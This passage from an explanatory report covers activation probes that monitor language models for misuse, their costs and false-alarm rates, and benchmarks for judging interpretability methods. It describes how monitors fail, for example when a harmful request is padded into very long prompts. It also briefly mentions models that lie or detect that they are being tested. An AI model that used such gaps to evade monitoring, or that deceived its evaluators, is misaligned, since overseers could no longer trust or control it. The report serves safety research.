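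| Highest average over ten tokens | +4, flagged | −1.4, let through |

Averaging all the token scores hides a short harmful passage, and taking the highest score lets one odd token trigger an alert. The third method avoids both errors here. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced it for probes, and Kramár and colleagues based their preferred design on it.

Anthropic's probes also score a reply while the model is writing it, so the system can stop a harmful reply partway. This complicates training, because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) handled this by averaging scores over 16 tokens and giving more weight in training to the positions with the highest averages. A position with an average of +3 counts about 400 times as much as one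 with an average of −3. The probe can therefore rate the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In live use, a running average replaces the 16-token window, so the system has to store only one number between tokens.

### Why probes are cheap

The model already computes its activations to write a reply, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, with 4,096 activations per layer, would need 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate small language model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

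Separate classifiers are expensive at this scale. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Later that year, Anthropic reported that its best method of reusing the model's own computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the cost, while adding only one layer's worth of computation.

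Rakuten's probe saves less money because it reads a second model instead of the one that answers customers. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, this second model is Llama 3.1 8B, which is smaller than the main model and processes every message alongside it. Rakuten has to pay to run the second model, although several probes could share it.

### Probes compared with language models

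Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini models prompted to detect cyber misuse. The table shows one of these models and three probes: the design they selected, one that averages all token scores, and one that adds up the highest scores from 20 separate scoring rules.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Highest-score probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
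| Harmless security prompts flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% | 6.0% |
| Very long harmless prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 82.1% |
| Short harmful prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| Harmful multi-turn conversations missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% | 20.9% |
| Very long harmful prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a weighted average of all the tests, its error was 2.64%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with wide margins of error. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that their probes perform better than language models and in another that they perform comparably. These results fit the second description better.

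These figures come from offline tests. Google has since deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this deployment, but they do not report how those probes perform on live traffic.

Anthropic's probe is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get such information from a model. In about 1.4% of them, the model gave harmful information and the probe did not flag it. With all classifiers set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe beat one fine-tuned language model and nearly matched another about three times as large. This is a more demanding comparison than Google's because the language models had also been trained for the task. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more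 often than the language models did.

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from English and Japanese messages to its AI agent. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a probe that uses sparse-autoencoder features to label each token. Goodfire reports an F1 score of 96%, which combines recall (the share of personal details found) with precision (the share of alerts that are correct). If both were 96%, the probe would miss 4% of personal details, and 4% of its alerts would be wrong. Goodfire does not give a separate false-alarm rate.

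When Goodfire prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal details, the model's F1 score was only 51%. The probe had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not, so reading activations may not account for the whole difference. DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned on the task, is a fairer comparison. It found as many details as the probe when a match had to be exact, and more when half of a detail was enough. Large language models that performed comparably without such training cost 10 to 500 times as much to run as the probe. Rakuten chose the probe and, according to Goodfire, now uses it to filter messages before further processing.

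### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful conversations and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A probe with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate will flag:

harmful: 1,000 × 90% = 900

harmless: 9,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 10,000

Only about 8% of the alerts are correct. If the company blocks every flagged conversation, it will block 11 innocent users for each guilty one. If staff spend three minutes reading each alert, the work will take about 545 hours a day, or 68 people working eight-hour shifts.

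A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also hard to achieve. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, a rate that would give the company 70,000 false alerts a day. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more misuse. Kramár and colleagues also tried a setting that gave missed attacks one-fifth as much weight. The same probe design then flagged 0.2% of ordinary coding prompts, but it missed 16.7% of short harmful prompts instead of 8.6%.

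The false alarms fall mostly on particular groups of users. Harmless security questions were about ten times as likely to set off the selected Gemini probe as ordinary coding prompts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was using probes to flag possible cyber misuse in real time and expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) quotes the company's warning that blocking will cause "friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". Anthropic says the classifiers for the later Claude Fable 5.1 also block some harmless or borderline requests to leave a wider safety margin.

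At Rakuten, a false alarm removes a harmless word from a message, while a miss exposes a customer's address to further processing. Rakuten therefore cared most about recall and could tolerate a false-alarm rate that would be unacceptable if each alert ended a conversation.

### What a second check changes

A company can send flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of blocking them immediately. Suppose this second check confirms 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the 10,000 harmless ones. The company can then use a more sensitive probe that flags 98% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. Most of the extra harmless conversations should be easy to clear, so suppose the second check wrongly confirms only 0.05% of them.

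| | Probe alone | Probe and second check | More sensitive probe and second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sent to the second check | none | 10,899 | 500,930 |
| Harmful conversations blocked | 900 | 810 | 882 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 9,999 | 200 | 445 |
| Share of blocked conversations that are harmful | 8% | 80% | 66% |

The second check makes automatic blocking far easier to defend. With the more sensitive probe and the second check, the company blocks almost as many harmful conversations as with the original probe alone, but fewer than a twentieth as many harmless ones. To do this, it must run the expensive classifier on 5% of traffic. These figures hold only if the second check does not repeat the probe's mistakes. If both wrongly flag a chemistry lesson, it will still be blocked.

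Google and Anthropic arrange the two stages differently. Kramár and colleagues tested a system with two thresholds. The probe alone clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and Gemini classifies the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, this system cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower weighted error, though the margins of error overlap.

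In Anthropic's system, the probe escalates suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 rather than blocking them itself. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. For example, if the probe's score is +3 and the classifier's is −5, the final score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6. With a cut-off of 0, the system would allow the exchange, even though the probe's score alone is above the cut-off.

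Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in what they call a shadow deployment. The term usually means that a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, 10 million queries would produce 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. If 1 in 10,000 queries were harmful, as in the example, at least 4,000 of those refusals would be mistakes. The true share of harmful queries is unknown, so we cannot tell from the refusal rate how many refusals were justified.

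Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, and describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the older one came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, where 0.38% is only 19. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older system, it refused 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the reduction about a third. A two-stage system without a probe refused even less, 0.036%, but needed eight times as much computing as the version with one. The probe therefore saved a lot of computing, but there is no sign that it reduced refusals.

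### When traffic differs from the training data

The averaging probe in Google's tests missed 14% of short harmful prompts and 99% of very long ones. Its training prompts were short, while the long test prompts typically surrounded a harmful request with hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, so the request had little effect on the average score. The highest-score probe caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, because a prompt with a million tokens has a million chances to produce a stray high score. Testing either probe only on short prompts would not have revealed its failure on long ones.

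Training on long prompts cut the miss rate of another probe design from 88% to 1.3%, but training took 22 times the resources. The selected probe reached 3.0% after training only on short prompts, because it combined token scores better. Multi-turn conversations remained difficult, perhaps because the training data included only 41 malicious ones. None of the probes or language models that Kramár and colleagues tested reliably stops people who try to evade detection.

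Rakuten's privacy rules created a similar problem. Goodfire could not train on customers' real details, so it trained its probes on invented messages and tested them on real ones. The sparse-autoencoder probe was more robust to the switch from invented to real messages than probes that read the activations directly, although most earlier studies had found no such advantage. Goodfire also split messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens, which avoids some of the problems with long inputs.

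A probe's misses are hard to notice because nobody reviews the conversations it lets through. In the example of 10 million conversations a day, the probe misses 100 harmful ones. Staff would have to read about 100,000 of the conversations that passed, chosen at random, to find one of these. A company therefore has to estimate the probe's detection rate with planted test cases, which may not resemble real misuse.

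### Does a probe count as interpretability?

Probes can be considered interpretability tools because they read information from a model's internal workings. Researchers first used them to find out what information a network's layers contain, and Anthropic describes its monitoring probes as "a technique that builds on our interpretability research". A probe that stops a harmful reply also changes a decision more directly than most of the explanations discussed in earlier sections.

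The other answer is that a monitoring probe is just a classifier with unusual inputs. The developer defines the concept by labelling examples, and the probe outputs a score without a reason. A user whose chemistry question is wrongly blocked can't learn why from the score, and neither can the engineer who has to fix the mistake. Anthropic compares the activations its probe uses to Claude's "gut intuitions" that a request is harmful. But like the covid-19 models, a probe could rely on a shortcut. If it relied on laboratory vocabulary, for example, that could explain the extra false alarms on harmless science.

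Probes count as interpretability tools under the broad definition used here, but they detect without explaining. For a company choosing a safeguard, it matters more whether activations reveal anything that a classifier reading the text would miss. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers. However, the probe read activations from Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers came from smaller models, so its advantage may come from the larger model. Its training labels came from a text classifier built on Sonnet 4. If that classifier catches everything the probe does, the probe's only benefit is that it uses less compute.

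Explanations could still help engineers reduce false alarms. Goodfire argues that developers can use sparse-autoencoder features to check whether a probe relies on meaningful signals. It says the features its own probe uses are very interpretable, but it has not published those results.

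## What interpretability benchmarks measure and how well they predict usefulness

Researchers test few interpretability methods against a practical result, such as how many personal details Rakuten's probe misses. They usually score the explanation or readout itself, and they often compare a method only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". These internal benchmarks are easy to run, and a high score often shows something true about a model. Few studies have checked whether high scores also predict usefulness, and their results are mostly discouraging.

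### Tests of accuracy and reconstruction

A feature attribution is faithful if its scores reflect what the model actually used. One common check is the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring parts of the input:

deletion score = output for the full input − output without the highest-scoring parts

Suppose a model gives an X-ray a 90% probability of pneumonia. Blanking out the tenth of the X-ray that the heat map marks reddest lowers this to 30%, a score of 0.6, while blanking out a random tenth lowers it only to 85%. The map evidently highlights pixels that affect the model's prediction. However, the model never saw X-rays with holes during training, so it may be reacting to the holes themselves.

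A heat map can pass this test and still be no use to a doctor. The maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment highlighted bones, which fairly described a model that estimated age, but clinicians followed the model's advice anyway. When a model is working well, a faithful map may show a radiologist only that the model used the lungs.

Another test checks whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers and recomputed the maps. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before, so they were mostly highlighting edges in the image. Failing this test is a good reason to drop a method, but the test is only a minimal requirement.

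For sparse autoencoders, the standard scores measure how well they rebuild activations and how few features they need to do it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, and the first term adds up the squared differences between them. The constant λ sets the penalty for each active feature. Suppose one autoencoder has an error of 4 with 20 active features, and another has an error of 3 with 40. At λ = 0.1 their totals are 6 and 7, so the first is better, but at λ = 0.02 the totals are 4.4 and 3.8, so the second is better.

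Nothing in an auditor's work determines which λ is right. A small reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will be useful to her, because one that recovers 95% of the variation in a model's activations could still lose the faint signal she needs, such as the model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested.

### SAEBench, RAVEL and MIB

Newer benchmarks test more than reconstruction. *SAEBench* (2025) scores sparse autoencoders on eight measures. In one, sparse probing, researchers pick the few features that best separate two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measure how accurately those features classify new texts. Another measures how well researchers can remove a body of knowledge from a model by suppressing features. Across more than 200 autoencoders, better reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably lead to better scores on the more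 practical measures. Sparse probing also requires labelled examples of the concept, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault does not have.

*RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can locate one property of a thing separately from its other properties. Suppose a method identifies the part of a model's activations that represents which country a city is in. Researchers run the model on a text about Paris and replace that part with the same part from a text about Tokyo. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the local language.

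RAVEL score = (share of intended changes that occur + share of other properties left unchanged) ÷ 2

A method that makes 90% of the intended changes and preserves 70% of the other properties scores 80%. Orgad and colleagues consider both measures relevant to model editing, since a developer who corrects one fact doesn't want to damage others. The score is much less relevant to a developer who doesn't yet know which property to look for.

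*MIB* (2025) has two parts, which according to Orgad and colleagues cover popular lines of research that previously had no common means of comparison. In the first part, a method has to locate a circuit, the small set of components responsible for a behaviour. Researchers leave the circuit intact, replace the activations everywhere else with activations from a different input, and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

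faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing intact) ÷ (full model − nothing intact)

Suppose the full model favours the right answer by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.3 and a model with nothing intact by 0.5. The circuit then recovers 2.8 of the 3.5 points that separate the full model from the one with nothing intact, so its faithfulness is 80%. In the benchmark's second part, a method has to locate a variable in the network, such as the digit carried in an addition. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better at this than the network's raw activations, and a method trained on labelled examples did best.

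A circuit that scores 80% may be a real discovery about how a model adds numbers and still not help a developer make any decision. Orgad and colleagues also point out that many circuit studies examine only the next word a model predicts, whereas users get whole replies.

### Predicting an AI's answer or judging the food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results on a proxy task carry over to a real one. They showed people 24 photographs of plates of food, each with a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time, and it explained its judgements with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

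In the proxy task, a typical human-grounded evaluation, 183 people who already knew the true fat content predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw only its answers, and 65 saw its answers with explanations. The explanations showed similar plates for half of the photographs and ingredients for the other half.

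| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. After the proxy task, 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed similar plates, but after the real task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. The proxy task's accuracy scores were less misleading, since they were tied and overall accuracy in the real task was also about equal. But they did not show that people would follow wrong advice 52% of the time with ingredients and only 37% with similar plates. Relying on people's preferences after the real task would have been even worse, because most preferred the ingredient lists, with which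 they followed wrong advice more often. The fraud analysts' ratings also poorly predicted how much fraud they caught.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort, because predicting an AI's answer requires studying its explanation, whereas people judging the food could accept the answer without doing so. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while doing the real task, and eight preferred the similar plates, as the proxy group had. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, but most were graduate students and might have differed from the online participants anyway.

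The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But comparing two formats on one everyday subject shows only that a proxy task can mislead, not how often it does. The more encouraging result, that explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, is also weaker than it looks. The statistical test treated about 2,000 answers as independent, although they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom had no explanations. People would also have been at least as accurate if they had simply copied the AI's answers.

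### Steering compared with simply asking

Steering is easy to compare with ordinary methods, because anyone can also change a model's behaviour by giving it an instruction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made this comparison on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used each method to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to unrelated instructions, with 500 concepts for each of the layers they tested. A language model then gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean:

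score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5 overall. If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero, as it is for a reply that talks enthusiastically about the bridge but ignores the question. This rule is sensible because strong steering can easily ruin a text.

Prompting was the best method for adding a concept to a model's output, and fine-tuning came second. The only competitive method that alters activations was one that Wu and colleagues had designed themselves and trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. They also did worse at detecting concepts.

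Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that part of the problem was the features' labels, which language models had written. They instead labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts. A feature was labelled "baseball", for example, if it was active in many posts with that tag and few without it. The features that best matched their tags steered the larger Gemma model far better than features had in AxBench. On several forums, they scored about as well as AxBench had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute, but prompting still worked better.

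This partly revises the earlier result, but the comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA figure came from AxBench's concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen used forum tags, which are probably easier. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original labels. However, easier labels can't be the whole explanation, because the tagged features nearly matched prompting at including the concept. Poor labels probably did reduce the autoencoders' performance. But fixing them this way requires labelled data, and the main attraction of a sparse autoencoder is that it finds features without any. A developer with tagged posts could also use them to compute a difference in means.

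Wang and colleagues (2025), whom Jørgensen and Hansen cite, found some correlation between how interpretable features are and how well they steer, strongest in very sparse autoencoders. In Jørgensen and Hansen's own tests, sparsity made little difference to steering. A developer choosing an autoencoder for steering would therefore learn little from its sparsity, which is one of the two numbers researchers most often report.

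Prompting had an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, but a user choosing a method has no reason to correct for that. Instructions may still fail in some cases. For example, telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a scenario was real might only have made it more suspicious, and AxBench includes no cases of this kind. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and consider it less suited to products than to research, where it can confirm what a feature does.

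### Probes with and without sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and at first tried mainly to improve their reconstruction scores. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda, says he learned little from the first half of that year. The team then began using the autoencoders for tasks with measurable results. In a study published in 2025, they trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, some on raw activations and others on autoencoder features. They expected the features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, because a readable concept ought to carry over to new cases, but the probes trained on raw activations mostly did better.

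The features might not help because they are calculated from the activations and so, as in Guo and colleagues' theorem, cannot contain any information the activations lack. They could help only by directing the probe towards concepts that still apply to new data. Rakuten's probe may be an example, since it handled the change from invented to real messages better with features than with raw activations.

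Nanda thinks sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on in a model, but do worse than simple probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want. The autoencoders helped little in AuditBench, which sets the first kind of task, although the investigator could not choose which prompts to run them on.

### Should researchers judge their work by its use?

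Nanda now recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety, such as making a model believe that it is not in a test, and then picking a task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Like Buçinca and colleagues, he uses the term "proxy task", but the one they criticised was predicting an AI's opinion of a plate of food, which nobody needs to do in practice. Developers would want a model that behaves naturally in tests. Nanda's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5. He credits its success to subtracting activations for one kind of prompt from those for another, but does not mention that most of the directions Anthropic suppressed were sparse-autoencoder features.

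Such tasks are supposed to show that a finding is true as well as useful. Nanda argues that researchers can easily fool themselves and that an objective task is a check on this. Orgad and colleagues also treat a successful application as evidence that a finding reflects the model and not an artefact of the analysis. A mistaken account of a model should usually fail when someone tries to use it, but success alone doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. In the hotel-review experiment, random heat maps also raised accuracy, even though they didn't explain the model. An application therefore supports an explanation only if a false explanation does worse under the same conditions.

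Orgad and colleagues want actionability to be a standard criterion for interpretability research, and want each method compared with prompting or fine-tuning where those could do the same job. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues do not require every project to have an immediate use, and they accept that exploratory work can give later researchers a starting point.

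In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) worries about what a demand for usefulness would leave out. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, a practical product. In 1609, Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope, and Venice's senators doubled his salary because it showed ships long before they were visible to the eye. He then pointed it at the sky, where it no longer served that practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was hoping to settle a great dispute of his time, not stargazing idly. Bau agreed and revised the text.

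The story shows that curiosity can pay off greatly, but it doesn't show how often, because people rarely tell stories about those who looked and found nothing. Bau also thinks researchers should use AI to study what thinking is, even if the answers have no practical use, because it gives them a second example of intelligence that they can take apart. A doctor's error rate is the wrong measure for that aim. Bau also considers it more important to use interpretability to increase people's own understanding, and that kind of work can have an outcome measure. For example, Orgad and colleagues mention researchers who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero to teach grandmasters, and one can test whether the grandmasters then play better.

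The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. Nanda's team still explores out of curiosity, but it aims to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that confirms the discovery. Whether two weeks is long enough surely depends on the research question.

In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh doubts that this compromise is stable. Research on a model's internals is slow and expensive, and it has to compete with black-box methods that are faster and cheaper. If only task results count, the research that survives will be whatever improved those results, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. This is a fair warning to research funders, but it gives a hospital or an auditor no reason to ignore the time and expense, which they would bear too.

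Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explaining how a model works could itself be a way to evaluate it, because two models with the same test scores may differ in whether they use sound reasoning or a shortcut. For an explanation to serve this purpose, they say, its claims about the model's workings must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

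One of their examples is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors, and a neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the model is inferring gender from a job, or just "male". Both interpretations fit the training data equally well, but researchers can find out which is right by testing the model on sentences about a female doctor or a man with another job.

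Lee and colleagues judge that none of four families of methods meets all three of their criteria. They rate probes as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and predictive, and sparse autoencoders as possibly falsifiable and predictive but not reproducible, partly because the features an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The CHIVE study comes close to measuring whether a method is predictive, since it scored predictions of what a model would do after an edit. The readouts it tested did not improve those predictions.

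### When a useful-looking task can be gamed

A practical task can also become a poor measure of usefulness once researchers optimise for it. If the models in a lie-detection test always wrote down their intention to lie before lying, a detector that only recognised such statements would get a perfect score, but it would miss every model that lied without writing this down. AuditBench may have a milder form of this problem, because its best tool did much better on models trained on documents describing their own behaviour.

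Internal benchmarks can also fail to reflect real problems, and this weakness is usually worse than in task-based tests. People can argue about whether a lie-detection test resembles real deception, but it is hard even to say what real problem a lower reconstruction error represents. Naming the goal at least lets critics check the task against it, and researchers can replace the task once it stops tracking the goal.

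Researchers can also make a task harder to game, for instance by planting a behaviour in several ways. It also helps to compare the tool with very simple methods. If a tool stops a classifier of biographies from relying on gender, researchers should check whether deleting words such as "she" would have worked equally well. Before running the test, they can write down which result would persuade them that the tool is not useful.

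Nanda concedes that the goals he cares about most concern future models, which nobody can test yet. Anyone who uses a task on today's models to judge progress toward those goals is assuming that future models will be similar enough, and even a carefully designed task can't confirm that.

### What internal benchmarks are still good for

Internal benchmarks are most helpful after a tool has failed. Suppose a trial finds that heat maps don't improve doctors' diagnoses. The trial alone can't show why. If the maps also fail the deletion test, they probably misrepresented the model, and the developer needs a better method. If they pass, the doctors may not have been able to use what the maps showed, and the developer should change the display, offer training or give up on maps. Zhong and colleagues did this kind of analysis to explain why only the gradients helped in Pando.

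These benchmarks also take little enough time and labor to use in everyday development. For most forums, Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole experiment in under 24 hours on a single computing node, while Jabbour and colleagues had to recruit 457 clinicians. A developer with 50 versions of a tool can't test them all on doctors, but she can discard those whose explanations barely change when the model does. There is much weaker evidence that the top-scoring version is the best of the rest, so she should be more cautious about assuming it is.

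Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, use a similar order in a five-level scheme. The lowest level requires an explanation to be accurate about the model and relevant to a particular user and task. Higher levels require review by independent experts, stable results and success on dozens of varied tasks. The top level requires someone to act on what the explanation suggests and confirm that it was right. Their showcase example is a method for finding interactions between genes, for which heart biologists reviewed the results blind, with random interactions mixed in. The scheme grew out of work on this method, so the method's high rating doesn't test the scheme. The order is still sensible, because an explanation that is wrong about the model is not a sound basis for repairing the model.

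In some settings, an accurate explanation is itself the desired outcome. When a US lender has to give its actual reasons for refusing credit, testing whether an explanation matches the model directly measures compliance.
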